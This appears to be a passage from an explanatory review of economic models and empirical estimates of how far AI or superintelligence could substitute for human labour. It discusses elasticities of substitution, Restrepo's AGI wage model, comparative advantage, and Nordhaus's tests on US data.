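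Kording and Marinescu reply that robots would only move the boundary between the sectors. They argue that the sectors could be renamed the "machine domain" and the "human domain", and the same equations would apply as long as people still did some work. The equations would still apply, but the numbers would have to change. A machine domain that includes robots and lorries would not double every six months, and the manufacturing estimate of 0.6 would be even less relevant to how well its output replaces human work. Kording and Marinescu accept that wages would fall to zero if machines could replace all labour, but consider this unlikely because complex robots are expensive and regulation could add to the cost.

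Even today, it is hard to separate physical work from thinking work. The paper puts physical work at 30% of the workforce, the share of US workers who need to use their feet or legs. It also reports that manual occupations account for 44% of employment, and that 60% of workers could work from home at the height of the pandemic, which would leave 40% in physical work. The last measure is closest to the paper's own definition, because it counts thinking jobs that require presence as physical work. A larger physical sector tends to delay or prevent the fall in wages, so the choice of measure affects the forecast.

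The line also depends on what people will accept through a screen. Kording and Marinescu point out that US school districts that taught remotely during the pandemic had significantly worse results, which suggests that lessons and classrooms are complements. Those results show that video calls were a poor substitute for a classroom with the tools of 2020. If a program could hold a child's attention, explaining fractions would move into the intelligence sector, but keeping order among thirty children would still need an adult in the room.

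## Why neither definitions nor economic theory settle the answer

The models give definite answers, given a value for σ and a list of the tasks that only people can do. Some people think they can reach an answer without those facts, but their arguments rely on claims that could turn out to be false. One group argues that a superintelligence can by definition do everything people do, so it will replace them everywhere. Another argues that economics guarantees people a place, because of comparative advantage, bottlenecks or the physical limits on production.

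### From a definition to dominance

In 1965 the mathematician Irving Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He called it the last invention that people would ever need to make. Nordhaus describes the economic version of this idea, in which people become superfluous because their work no longer makes any difference to output. Getting from Good's machine to that conclusion takes four steps:

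1. A superintelligence does all intellectual work better than any person.
2. It can also do all physical work, by directing machines.
3. It does the work more cheaply than people do.
4. Buyers value its work as much as a person's.

Only the first step is true by definition.

The second goes beyond what Good and Bostrom defined, since both wrote about intellect alone. A superintelligence could write a perfect care plan for a patient and still have no physical means of changing a dressing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, a theoretical study of growth and wages, fills this gap by assuming that computers can control whatever hardware a job needs. When necessary, he counts the energy for physical work as part of "computational resources". This is reasonable in a model, but cheaper chips are then only part of what the economy needs, and the history of chip prices is not evidence about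 the price of motors or power stations.

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) that accuracy gets disproportionately expensive as it approaches perfection. A packing plant might therefore let a camera sort the obviously good apples and leave the doubtful ones to an inspector. They studied 420 tasks that depend partly on sight, across 263 occupations, and estimated that individual firms could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks. Most of the saving came from automating part of a task. The 11% figure rises sharply if one supplier can sell the same system to the whole economy and spread the development cost.

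Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, but they base their cost estimates on adapting existing vision models. A superintelligence would presumably have much of the needed accuracy without that expense. The important cost would then be that of running it, which the definition of superintelligence does not specify.

The fourth step fails whenever buyers want a person to do the work. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a reply to Restrepo, gives the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement are part of what spectators pay for. A robot that ran 100 metres in five seconds would not replace sprinters. Restrepo instead asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist over a tireless system with the skill of a whole team of experts, or keep a sick child from better treatment because it lacked "the human touch". He treats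 a preference for people as a disadvantage for machines that enough extra computing can overcome.

That seems plausible for medicine, where patients mainly want to recover, but much less so for sport, because more computing can't turn a machine into a person. The outcome therefore depends partly on how much people spend on services like sport rather than services like medicine, and this could change as they get richer. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that rising incomes shift demand towards healthcare, entertainment and education.

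Even a widespread preference for human work may not stop AI from dominating the economy. *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?* (Narayanan and Pace, 2025) models consumers who choose between human-made and AI-made goods. In this model, if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is above one, AI-made goods take nearly all spending once they are cheap enough, although some people still buy the human-made version.

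### Comparative advantage

The best-known argument that people will always have work comes from David Ricardo's theory of trade. A country that is worse at making everything can still gain by specialising in what it is least bad at. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin apply this argument to a superintelligence that surpasses people as people surpass ants. Even a vastly superior being has limited time or computing power, so it may gain by leaving some jobs to weaker creatures.

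Suppose an hour of computing, including the robot it controls, can draft 100 contracts or clean 10 rooms, while a person can draft one contract or clean one room in an hour. The machine is better at both, but its lead is smaller in cleaning. A person who cleans a room frees a tenth of an hour of computing, enough to draft 10 contracts. Trade can therefore make that person's hour worth up to ten times what it would produce if they drafted contracts.

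The wage could still be tiny. If an hour of computing costs 10 cents, nobody will pay a person more than one cent to clean a room. One cent buys 10 contracts, but making bread also takes land and energy, and the owners of data centres may be bidding for both. If a loaf cost a dollar, the cleaner would have to work 100 hours to buy one. Ricardo's theory doesn't guarantee people a large share of income either. With a thousand hours of computing for each hour of human work, they would earn about 0.01% of the total.

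Comparative advantage also doesn't always determine who does a task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) studies work done as a sequence of steps. However large a person's advantage at one step, the cheapest arrangement can give that step to AI if the steps around it are suitable for AI. For instance, a copy-editor may write better headlines than a program. But if the program writes the article and lays out the page, stopping it to consult her could cost more than the better headline is worth.

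### Bottlenecks and physical limits

When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, workers who do a task that machines can't are protected. The bottleneck argument relies on this, but it also assumes that there will always be such a task. Nineteenth-century lightning calculators had one only until machines could add. To show that a task will protect workers, one has to show that machines cannot do it at any affordable cost and that the economy cannot grow without more of it.

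Checking what AI systems produce is a popular candidate for a bottleneck that keeps human labour valuable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will keep some value by deciding what the systems should aim for and by acting as verifiers of last resort, since unchecked AI work creates liability. But it calls this advantage "strictly provisional", because as AI systems get better at simulating the physical world and the consequences of actions, they can measure risks that now require human experience. How soon this happens depends on how the systems develop, which the economic theory of bottlenecks cannot predict.

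Production also needs energy and materials, which seems to limit how far information could take over the economy. Nordhaus lists fresh water, oxygen and exotic minerals as other possible limits, but replies that the resources needed per unit of output can in theory fall as fast as output rises. He gives computing as an example. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, used about 150 kilowatts, or roughly 55 watts for each operation per second. A desktop computer in 2015 used about 75 watts for ten trillion operations per second. The energy needed per operation had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion, which Nordhaus rounds to ten trillion.

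The comparison rebuts the claim that physical limits must prevent computing from getting much cheaper, but it is less convincing for the rest of the economy. Better design can reduce the energy needed to lift bricks or heat a house, but not by a factor of a trillion, because a better crane doesn't make a brick lighter. Nordhaus says the issues are too deep for his paper to treat adequately.

Physical limits would do little to help workers in any case, because the income from scarce energy goes to the owners of the power stations and the land under the solar panels.

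### Restrepo's stronger claim

Restrepo goes further than either group. In his model, labour's share of income falls to zero, whatever the elasticity of substitution across tasks, if computing resources grow without limit and the economy develops *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing.

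He calls work a bottleneck if output cannot grow indefinitely unless the economy does more of that work or its price rises without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people, science and national security. Other work is supplementary, so the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests that this category includes crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

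If people alone did a bottleneck task, its price would keep rising as the rest of the economy grew. Eventually the price would exceed the cost of doing the task with computing, and firms would automate it. People can keep doing supplementary work, but only while it is too cheap to be worth automating.

Once computing can do all the bottleneck work, a worker is worth the computing they save. If a job takes 10 units of computing, a person doing it adds as much to output as 10 more units would. Leaving aside supplementary work, output is proportional to all the computing in the economy plus the computing its workers save, so more computing raises output but not wages.

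A small example shows how abrupt the change can be. An economy has 100 workers and two tasks, and its output is the square root of the product of the amounts done of each task. A worker can do one unit of either task, and a unit of computing can do one unit of any task that is automatable. The economy has no computing in the first row of the table and 10,000 units in the other two.

| Tasks that computing can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
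|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| One | 1,000 | 5 | 50% |
| Both | 5,050 | 0.5 | 1% |

Automating one task raises the wage tenfold, because all the workers move to the other task, which has become the bottleneck. Automating that task too raises output fivefold but cuts the wage by 90%. If half the workers stopped working, output would drop by 29% with one task automated (second row) but by only 0.5% with both automated (third row), which is what Restrepo means by "we would not be missed".

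He also proves that total wages never fall below those of an economy without AI. If they did, some workers could leave, set up a zone without AI and earn what they earned before. This guarantees little in the example, where the first and last rows have the same wage. Thompson and colleagues object that today's economy is already partly automated, so the relevant change is from partial to full automation, and workers might well lose from it. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if land or another finite resource also limits output, because people in the separate zone would have to compete for it.

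*Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026), a set of lecture slides, presents Restrepo's result alongside one from Jones and Tonetti. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if some tasks permanently need people, labour's share of income approaches one and growth eventually slows to 0.5% a year. Labour could end up with none of the income or all of it, depending on whether machines can do the last essential tasks.

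The premise could be weaker without changing the argument much. Thompson and colleagues point out that AI doesn't need to do every task, only enough of them for output to keep growing. It wouldn't need to replace human sprinters, for example. But which tasks are enough, and whether machines can do them, are still empirical questions.

Restrepo's result also leaves open how much computing it would take to replace a worker. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain performs, matching eight billion people would take between 80,000 and eight million times today's capacity. Labour's share could still be as high as a half at that point, and capacity would have to grow another hundredfold to bring it down to 1%. An AI system might need far less computing than a brain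 to do the same job, or far more if it had to run a robot or make up for a missing human touch. The date of labour's decline could move by decades depending on how much computing each worker's job requires.

The second premise is a forecast. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. Specialised chips kept improving for longer, and better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have. But both kinds of improvement have limits. Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given, so his model cannot show whether building that much would be economically worthwhile.

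### Models with little trade, and models with mixed firms

Restrepo assumes that AI and people sell their work in the same competitive markets. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead treats AI and people as separate agents that pass a fixed stock of money back and forth. Each agent chooses what fractions of its money to spend on its own production and on others, aiming for as much benefit per period as possible in the long run.

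Suppose agent B spends all its money on A. If A spends only on its own production, it eventually holds all the money, whereas if it spends everything on B, it holds half. A therefore gains by switching its spending to B only if a dollar spent on B brings more than twice the benefit of a dollar spent on its own production. A superintelligence might have no reason to buy anything from people, and then the money they spent on it would never return to them. Cai and colleagues find equilibria in which the weaker agents avoid the powerful ones and get no benefit from them.

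The model fixes the benefit from each dollar spent, so prices can't adjust. In an ordinary market, people without customers would cut their prices until AI's owners found something worth buying. The result also requires AI systems to keep their own earnings. If people own the systems, the owners receive the earnings and can spend them on other people's work.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models firms that can employ people, copies of an AI system, or both. Its main example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at both trades but help others work together. A copy of the AI costs 1 to run, and anyone who stays out of production gets 0.25. Without AI, coders and writers earn 4.15 each. When AI surpasses everyone at coding and writing but not at coordination, the specialists still have work serving a small market, but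 they earn only 0.39 each.

If AI also coordinates much better than people, it barely meets the paper's threshold for superintelligence. One giant AI firm then serves the large market. Coders and writers keep their jobs in the small market, but the coordinators lose theirs. Imas and colleagues attribute the surviving jobs to comparative advantage, and say that the example does not cover further improvement in the superintelligence.

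Whether jobs survive also depends on what people get if they stay out of production. In another version, they get 1 instead of 0.25. All twelve specialists then lose their jobs as soon as AI becomes moderately good at coordination, even though this AI scores only 4 at coding and writing and the specialists score 9 at their own trade. An AI far below superintelligence can thus eliminate jobs that would survive a superintelligence if people accepted less.

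### Two economies with the same superintelligence

Two hypothetical countries, Aster and Birch, rent the same superintelligence at the same price. In each, half of all spending goes to AI and half to human work.

Aster has cheap robots that can lay bricks, pick fruit and lift patients. Its people are happy with AI teachers and musicians, and its laws allow AI systems to prescribe drugs, drive lorries and run companies. Birch's robots work reliably only in warehouses. Its people want human teachers, nurses and performers, and its laws require a licensed person to approve every prescription and be present in every classroom. Suppose that, as a result, σ is 2 in Aster and 0.5 in Birch.

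When the price of AI falls a hundredfold relative to wages, AI's share of spending rises from 50% to 99% in Aster but falls to about 9% in Birch, even though the superintelligence itself is the same in both countries. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) finds a similar division in a model that also includes physical capital. More artificial labour lowers people's total labour income if it is a close enough substitute for human labour, and raises it if it is not.

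Either country could change. A reliable robot hand or a generation raised with AI tutors could make Birch more like Aster, and Aster could become more like Birch if it required by law a human teacher in every classroom. Trade would matter too, since Birch's companies could buy legal drafting from Aster, though its patients couldn't import bedside nursing.

In Narayanan and Pace's model, σ rises with AI's capabilities. They assume that it starts at zero and increases steadily as computing grows exponentially. With values they suggest as starting points, σ would reach one after about 20 years. But one of those values is the rate at which language models' prediction errors fall as computing grows, and they give no evidence that employers or customers become more willing to replace people at the same rate. Starting from zero also implies that people and AI must initially work in fixed proportions,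 which Narayanan and Pace describe as an artefact of the formula.

A steady rise also leaves out how people respond to a bottleneck. If nursing becomes the most expensive thing in Birch, inventors have more reason to build a robot nurse, and nurses to push for a law that bans it. A value of σ measured before either group succeeds may be a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

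## Estimates of substitution from past data

Nobody can yet observe a superintelligence competing with people for work, but economists have decades of estimates of how easily firms replace labour with machines, buildings and computers. They usually infer σ from how the mix of inputs, or each input's share of cost, changes when relative prices change.

Suppose two towns have similar furniture factories and machines cost the same in both, but wages are 10% higher in the first. If σ is 0.5, factories in the first town use about 5% more machinery per worker. They also pay each worker 10% more, so their ratio of machinery spending to total wages is about 5% lower than in the second town. If σ is 1.5, the ratio is about 5% higher. An economist who knows the wages and spending in both towns can calculate σ, provided nothing else differs between them.

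### When inventions arrive at the same time

Something else usually does differ, especially between two dates in the same place. Suppose that over ten years wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms' spending on machines rises by 3% relative to their wage bills. By the simple rule, σ is 1.3. But suppose someone also invented a better lathe in those years, which alone would have raised relative spending on machines by 8%. Then the rise in wages must have lowered it by 5%, and the true σ is 0.5, even though the recorded prices and quantities are the same in both cases.

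In 1978 the economists Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved that a time series of output, inputs and marginal products, however long, is not enough to determine σ (Oberfield and Raval, 2021, *Micro Data and Macro Technology*). Some researchers get round this by assuming that invention favours neither capital nor labour, or that it favours one of them at a steady rate. Their estimates then depend heavily on the assumption. In 1976 Ernst Berndt assumed that invention was neutral and found a σ of one for the United States, while later studies that allowed it to favour one input found values from 0.5 to 0.9.

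Time-series methods may also be biased downwards. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2013) cites simulations by León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman in which artificial data generated with a σ above one produced estimates that were much too low. The many time-series estimates below one are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Prices that differ for reasons unrelated to invention would give better estimates.

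### American factories

Oberfield and Raval look for such prices in the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants in each round. They compare plants in the same industry across commuting zones, groups of counties within which people commute to work. Wage differences between zones persist (the correlation between wages in 1990 and in 2000 is 0.93), so managers have had time to choose different equipment. Where wages are 10% higher, plants spend about 5% to 7% less on capital relative to their wage bills, which puts σ between 0.3 and 0.5 within a plant.

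A town's wages might be high because its factories use unusual technology, which would again bias the estimate. To check, Oberfield and Raval use only the wage differences that come from outside manufacturing. For example, people accept lower pay to live somewhere with a pleasant climate, and factories have to pay more when other local employers are expanding. Estimates based on these differences range from about 0.3 to 0.6. Comparing plants owned by the same company gives 0.55 to 0.65, though a company that sets similar pay at all its sites could push that figure up.

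The σ for a whole sector is higher than the σ for a plant. When wages rise, plants that rely on machinery can undercut plants that rely on labour, and customers move towards them. The sector then uses more capital per worker even if no plant has changed its methods. In 1955 Hendrik Houthakker described an economy in which every plant uses capital and labour in fixed proportions, a σ of zero, and yet the economy as a whole has a σ of one. In its simplest form, Oberfield and Raval's formula for combining the two effects is

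σ for the sector = (1 − χ) · σ within plants + χ · ε

Here ε (epsilon) measures how readily customers switch between the products of different plants, and χ (chi) measures how much the plants differ in their use of capital. χ is 0 if all plants use the same mix of machines and people, and 1 if some use only machines and the rest use only people. It averages about 0.1 in US industries. With χ at 0.1, for example, a σ of 0.4 within plants and an ε of 3 give a σ of 0.66 for the sector.

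The full calculation, which also allows for materials and for switching between industries, gives 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing. Shifts between plants account for about a third of the total. Kording and Marinescu's 0.6 for intelligence and physical output is the midpoint of that range. Oberfield and Raval also consider a slower adjustment, in which changes in wages alter which technologies are available. σ then lies between their main estimate and the dividing line of one.

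Even for ordinary capital, σ varies between countries. In an earlier version of *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated σ at about 0.7 for the US and found substantially higher values in less-developed countries. The formula would produce that pattern if plants in poorer countries differed more from one another.

### Countries where machines became cheaper

Karabarbounis and Neiman estimate a σ of about 1.25 by comparing countries rather than factories. In data on 59 countries, each with at least 15 years of figures between 1975 and 2012, they find that labour's share of company income fell further where investment goods, such as machines and buildings, became cheaper relative to consumer goods.

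Labour's share of income and the price of investment goods both fell in much of the world, and two falling trends can look related even when they aren't. Karabarbounis and Neiman remove whatever was common to all countries and use only the differences between them, so the worldwide trend they want to explain can't produce the result by itself.

The relative price of investment goods fell by about 25% worldwide. If capital receives 40% of income, their σ of 1.25 implies that labour's share should fall by roughly (1.25 − 1) × 25% × 40%, or 2.5 percentage points. That is half of the five-point decline they found.

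They also examine rival explanations. Labour's share could have fallen because companies raised their profit margins, but allowing for this barely changes the estimate. Machines could also have improved faster in the countries where they became cheaper. If that improvement followed the same pattern as general productivity growth, it would have inflated the estimate of σ by less than 0.05.

The result is less secure in other respects. When Karabarbounis and Neiman use labour's share of the whole economy instead of the company sector, the relationship is no longer statistically significant, and the data can't rule out a σ of one. They have a good reason to prefer the company figures, because the income of self-employed people mixes wages with profit, but an estimate that depends on this choice is fragile. They also assume that the yearly cost of using a machine moves in line with its purchase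 price. That holds between two steady states, but the yearly cost also depends on interest rates, which can drift for a long time while a country industrialises.

Glover and Short (2019) instead estimate σ from the paths economies take toward a steady state. Using Karabarbounis and Neiman's public data, they find a σ near or below one and conclude that growth in capital per worker cannot explain the worldwide fall in labour's share. Oberfield and Raval reach the same conclusion for US manufacturing, where they attribute the fall to inventions that favoured capital.

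Reviews of the literature support the lower figures. Karabarbounis and Neiman themselves, citing surveys by Pol Antràs and Robert Chirinko, acknowledge that most estimates are below one, though the range is very wide. *Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share* describes the estimates as tending to fall below or around one, and Trammell and Korinek recommend starting from a value below one when exploring ideas about growth. Oberfield and Raval list some exceptions, including Thomas Piketty's estimate of 1.3 to 1.6. For capital as a whole, the best guess is somewhat below one, but the estimates vary too much to exclude a value slightly above it.

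### Computers and software

Computers and software make up only a small part of capital, and they may be easier or harder to substitute for people than warehouses or lorries are. In a preliminary draft dated April 2026, Bontadini and colleagues estimate the elasticities for computers and software separately. They use data on nine industries, including manufacturing, retail, finance and the arts, in ten European Union countries, the United Kingdom and the United States.

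They leave out mining, energy and construction because the data omit land, which matters in those industries. They also exclude the information industry, where firms use software to make software and substitution may follow a different pattern. They average the yearly changes over two periods, 1998–2007 and 2011–2019, to keep the financial crisis and the pandemic from distorting the results. That leaves at most 216 observations.

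With only two inputs, they estimate σ at 0.54 between all capital and labour, within Oberfield and Raval's range. Their estimate is 0.82 between computing (hardware, communications equipment and software) and everything else, and 0.39 between software alone and everything else. The estimates imply that computing accounts for about 5% of costs and software about 2%. If σ stayed the same at any scale, unlimited computing would raise output by about 27% and unlimited software by about 1.4%, according to the ceiling formula from the task models.

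Firms choose among more than two inputs. When computers get cheaper, a shop may buy more of them, employ fewer clerks and pay a consultant to reorganise the stockroom. To measure substitution among several inputs, Bontadini and colleagues use the *Morishima elasticity*. It is the percentage change in the ratio between two inputs when the price of one of them changes by 1%, with all other prices fixed and the firm free to adjust every input. As with σ, when an input gets cheaper, spending on it rises relative to spending on the other input if the elasticity is above one, and falls if it is below one.

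The table gives the elasticity between the input in each row and the input whose price changes.

| | Price of computing changes | Price of other physical capital changes | Price of other intangibles changes | Wages change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | – | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Other physical capital | 0.61 | – | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Other intangibles | 0.65 | 0.61 | – | 0.55 |
| Labour | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.75 | – |

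"Other intangibles" are assets such as research and ways of organising work. All twelve elasticities lie between 0.38 and 0.89. When computing becomes 10% cheaper, firms use about 6% more of it per hour of labour, so they spend about 4% less on it relative to pay. When wages rise by 10%, firms use only about 4% more computing per hour of labour. Bontadini and colleagues report no margins of error for the elasticities, so it is hard to judge whether the highest differ from 1.

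For all three kinds of capital, the ratio of capital to labour responds more to a change in the price of capital than to a change in wages. This may explain a little of the disagreement over capital as a whole, because Karabarbounis and Neiman use differences in the price of capital while Oberfield and Raval use differences in wages. But the gaps between the two elasticities in the table are at most 0.2, and none is large enough to raise an elasticity from below one to above one.

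### What happens when computing keeps getting cheaper

Bontadini and colleagues use their estimates to simulate cost shares over forty years. In the second period, the price of computing fell by only 0.6% a year on average, while the price of labour rose by 1.8%. If these trends continue, labour's share declines slightly, mainly because of technical changes unrelated to prices. If the price of computing instead falls by 10% a year, computing's share drops to zero within thirty years and labour's share rises. It rises further if computing gets 20% cheaper each year and other intangibles 10% cheaper.

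This is Baumol's cost disease again. One sentence in the draft wrongly links an elasticity below one to a rising share for the cheaper input. The draft's equation and simulated shares both correctly show that share falling.

The direction of the simulated change is more reliable than the figures for later years. In the model, each equal percentage cut in the price of computing lowers its cost share by the same number of percentage points, so continued price cuts eventually reduce a small share to zero. The published elasticities also imply that, once the share is below about 1.6%, firms buy less computing when it gets cheaper. No sensible firm would do that, so the model is unrealistic below that share.

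### What the accounts miss

Bontadini and colleagues warn that cloud computing can make σ look too low. Suppose an insurer pays 100 in wages and 10 for software it owns, then starts renting a cloud AI system for another 10. Statisticians usually record the rent as a purchased service, like cleaning, so the insurer still appears to spend 10 on information capital for every 100 in wages, when it really spends 20. If many firms did this as AI became cheaper, an economist would see prices fall but no rise in information's share. Firms spent little on AI rented this way before 2020, so the problem is a bigger concern for future estimates than for these.

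Official price indices also miss much of the improvement in AI. Bontadini and colleagues construct their own index from 19 AI models released between March 2023 and March 2026. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long, and the price per token fell by about 24.5% a year, though the margin of error includes no fall at all. The price fell by 38.5% a year when divided by each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. This adjusted figure depends on where the capabilities scale starts, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every score would make the adjusted price fall more slowly.

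Errors in measured prices do not necessarily reverse a finding that σ is below one. If computing became cheaper at twice the recorded rate in every industry, and wages were measured correctly, then relative spending on computing and labour responded less to each percentage change in price than it appeared to. An elasticity of 0.59 would become about 0.8, still below one. Errors that differ between industries could distort the estimate more.

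Excluding the information industry matters too. In US data for 1987 to 2024, Bontadini and colleagues find that most of the rise in digital capital's share of income was in industries that produce software. The share rose modestly in other industries, though the rise is larger when they count payments for cloud services as capital income. Software firms may replace labour with computing more easily than shops and hotels. But their capital share would also rise if a few of them earned monopoly profits, so the increase doesn't show that σ is above one, even in software.

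### Remote and in-person work

In a 2025 article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett divides work into tasks that people can do remotely and tasks they must do in person. He used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to classify work tasks, and it labelled about 34% of them as remote. He assumes these are roughly the tasks that AI could automate. He then fits a CES production function with remote and in-person work as inputs to US data from 2008 onwards. The best fit has a σ of about 12.

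Barnett uses an optimistic σ of 10 and a pessimistic σ of 0.5 in his forecasts. If AI multiplies the remote workforce by a thousand, output rises about 300-fold with a σ of 10. With a σ of 0.5, it rises by a factor of 1.5 to 3, depending on how many people move from remote to in-person jobs. With a σ of exactly one, it would rise about tenfold if nobody moved.

The high figure comes mostly from the pandemic, when about a third of the workforce began working online. The jobs that moved online were the easiest to move, such as accounting, so the episode is little help in estimating how easily information could replace physical work such as bricklaying. Government spending also supported output while people stayed at home, and the model counts that support as an effect of remote work. Both problems push the estimate up. The low figure also has a weak basis, since it comes from a study of inflation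 in developing countries that used a rough value for how readily households switch between food and other goods.

Even a correct estimate of 10 could mislead. A published reply to Barnett illustrates this with a hypothetical economy of accountants and bricklayers. Accounting initially receives 34% of spending. Three-quarters of its cost is remote work, and the rest is in-person work, such as counting stock in a warehouse. Bricklaying has the opposite mix. Neither trade can change its mix much, but customers switch readily between the two trades, with an elasticity of 44.

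Oberfield and Raval's formula also applies to this economy, with trades in place of plants. χ is about 0.23, so the average σ is about 10, because customers' willingness to switch outweighs the rigidity within each trade. An economist who saw only small changes in prices would measure a σ of about 10, put it into a CES function and predict that a thousandfold increase in remote work would raise output several hundredfold.

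Instead, customers switch to accounting, until almost everyone who works in person is counting stock. In-person work was 58% of all costs at the start and is 25% of the cost of accounting, so output can rise to only about 58 ÷ 25, or 2.3, times its original level. The measured σ begins at 10 and falls almost to zero. In-person work looked easy to replace only because customers could switch away from the trade that used most of it. The in-person work within accounting was always a bottleneck, but it was too small a share of the total to show up in the average.

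The example shows that the same measured elasticity can be compatible with either 2.3-fold or 300-fold growth. Nobody regards an audit as a replacement for a wall, and the example isn't a forecast.

A low average can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose people spend half their money on phone calls, which machines connect, and half on home care, which people provide. The elasticity of substitution between the two services is 0.5. Robots could replace carers with an elasticity of 5, but they are so expensive that nobody uses them. An economist would measure an overall σ of about 0.5 and conclude that carers were safe from replacement. If robots became cheap enough to account for half the cost of care, and spending on the two services were still equal, σ would be 3.5.

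### Applying past estimates to superintelligence

All these estimates use data from before AI could do much of what people do. Oberfield and Raval's factory data end in 2007, Karabarbounis and Neiman's country data in 2012, and the industry data in 2019. Office computers in those years mostly followed instructions people had written in advance, so they could run a payroll but not answer an employee's complaint about it. Bontadini and colleagues accept that the elasticities could rise above one if AI takes over work that has needed human judgement. There is no settled estimate for AI itself, so *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* simulates a 1% fall in the price of AI twice, once with AI as a substitute for formal workers and once as a complement.

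The data also combine substitution within tasks and substitution across them, and Bontadini and colleagues point out that nobody can separate the two without data on individual tasks. Suppose that, in the plant formula applied to tasks, χ is 0.5 and the measured σ is 0.6. The elasticity could be 1 within tasks and 0.2 across them, or 0.2 within tasks and 1 across them. Past data on prices and cost shares could be the same in both cases. But if machines take over half the work and can do unlimited amounts of it, while people keep doing the other half, output can never rise by more than about 19% in the first case and can rise forever in the second.

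An estimate might isolate substitution across tasks if machines and people were perfect substitutes within every task, as Jones and Tonetti assume. Bontadini and colleagues consider this a very strong assumption. Even if it held, shifting tasks to cheaper machines would raise the measured σ.

The past data differ most from the superintelligence case in the size of the price changes. Oberfield and Raval define σ for a whole sector as the response to a small change in relative prices, and they deliberately do not claim that it stays the same after a large one. In the second period of the industry data, the price of computing fell by about 5% in total. If the adjusted price of AI kept falling by 38.5% a year, it would fall by 99% in under ten years.

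A change that large can lead firms to reorganise production instead of just adjusting their mix of inputs. Bontadini and colleagues give the example of Amazon. An economist could have used data from ordinary bookshops to estimate how many more computers a shop would buy for each assistant when computers became cheaper, but the data included no bookseller without a shop.

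## Signs of substitution in national accounts and investment

Economists can look for the effects of σ instead of estimating it directly. If information is replacing labour across the economy, there should be signs such as a rising capital share of national income and faster productivity growth. Statistical agencies already publish most of these figures, so this method needs no data on individual factories or tasks. However, each figure can also change for other reasons.

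### Nordhaus's seven tests

In the 2015 version of his paper, Nordhaus applied seven tests to US data, one on consumer spending and six on production. He wanted a "running scoreboard" that others could update.

| What should happen if information is taking over | What happened in the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards products that get cheaper | It shifted slightly the other way, 1929–2012 | Negative |
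| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and was slightly slower after 1990 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, at an increasing rate | They got cheaper by 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
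| Capital grows faster than output, by an increasing margin | It grew more slowly than output in all three periods | Negative |
| Information's share of the capital stock rises | It rose from about 5% in 1960 to 10% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth speeds up | Real wages grew by 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

For the consumer test, Nordhaus compared price changes with spending changes in dozens of categories, such as owner-occupied housing and food on farms. Between 1929 and 2012, when a product's price rose 10% relative to others, its share of spending rose about 4%, which implies a σ of about 0.56. From 1990 to 2013 the relationship reversed, with a σ of about 1.17, but it was too weak to rule out chance. Information products alone showed no clear pattern. Computers and similar equipment got about 21% cheaper a year and gained share, while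 video equipment got 11% cheaper a year and lost share.

He set the warning level for capital's share of income at 80%, because growth in his simulation passes 20% a year at about that point. Capital received roughly 40% of income when he wrote. If that share rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years.

Nordhaus used the same 80% mark for information's share of the capital stock and concluded that the share would not reach 80% within a century. The comparison is loose because the mark comes from capital's share of income, a different quantity. His measure of information capital also includes films, music and all research and development, including work on drugs and engines. Information-processing equipment alone fell from 4.5% of the capital stock in 1990 to 3.7% in 2012.

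Both positive tests compare sums of money at current prices, so unlike most of the other tests, they don't depend on how well statisticians measure improvements in quality.

Nordhaus also looked at warfare, which he considered further ahead than any sector except the technology industry in substituting information technology for other inputs. Yet pay had risen slightly as a share of US defence output over two decades.

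### The later list

In 2017 Nordhaus dropped the tests on capital-goods prices and wages and stopped counting the consumer test. He added a test of σ itself and a test for growth that official statistics miss. The article published in 2021 has the same six tests.

His estimates of σ between capital and labour depend on what he assumes about invention over the same period. Using data on US businesses from 1948 to 2014, he estimated σ at 1.08 if invention favoured neither input and 0.66 if it favoured one of them at a steady rate. He called the result ambiguous. He also estimated σ between information capital and other capital for 2000 to 2015, and got 0.71 for information-processing equipment and 1.25 for software. These figures cover changes such as replacing filing cabinets with a database, so they are weak evidence of how easily software replaces the filing clerk.

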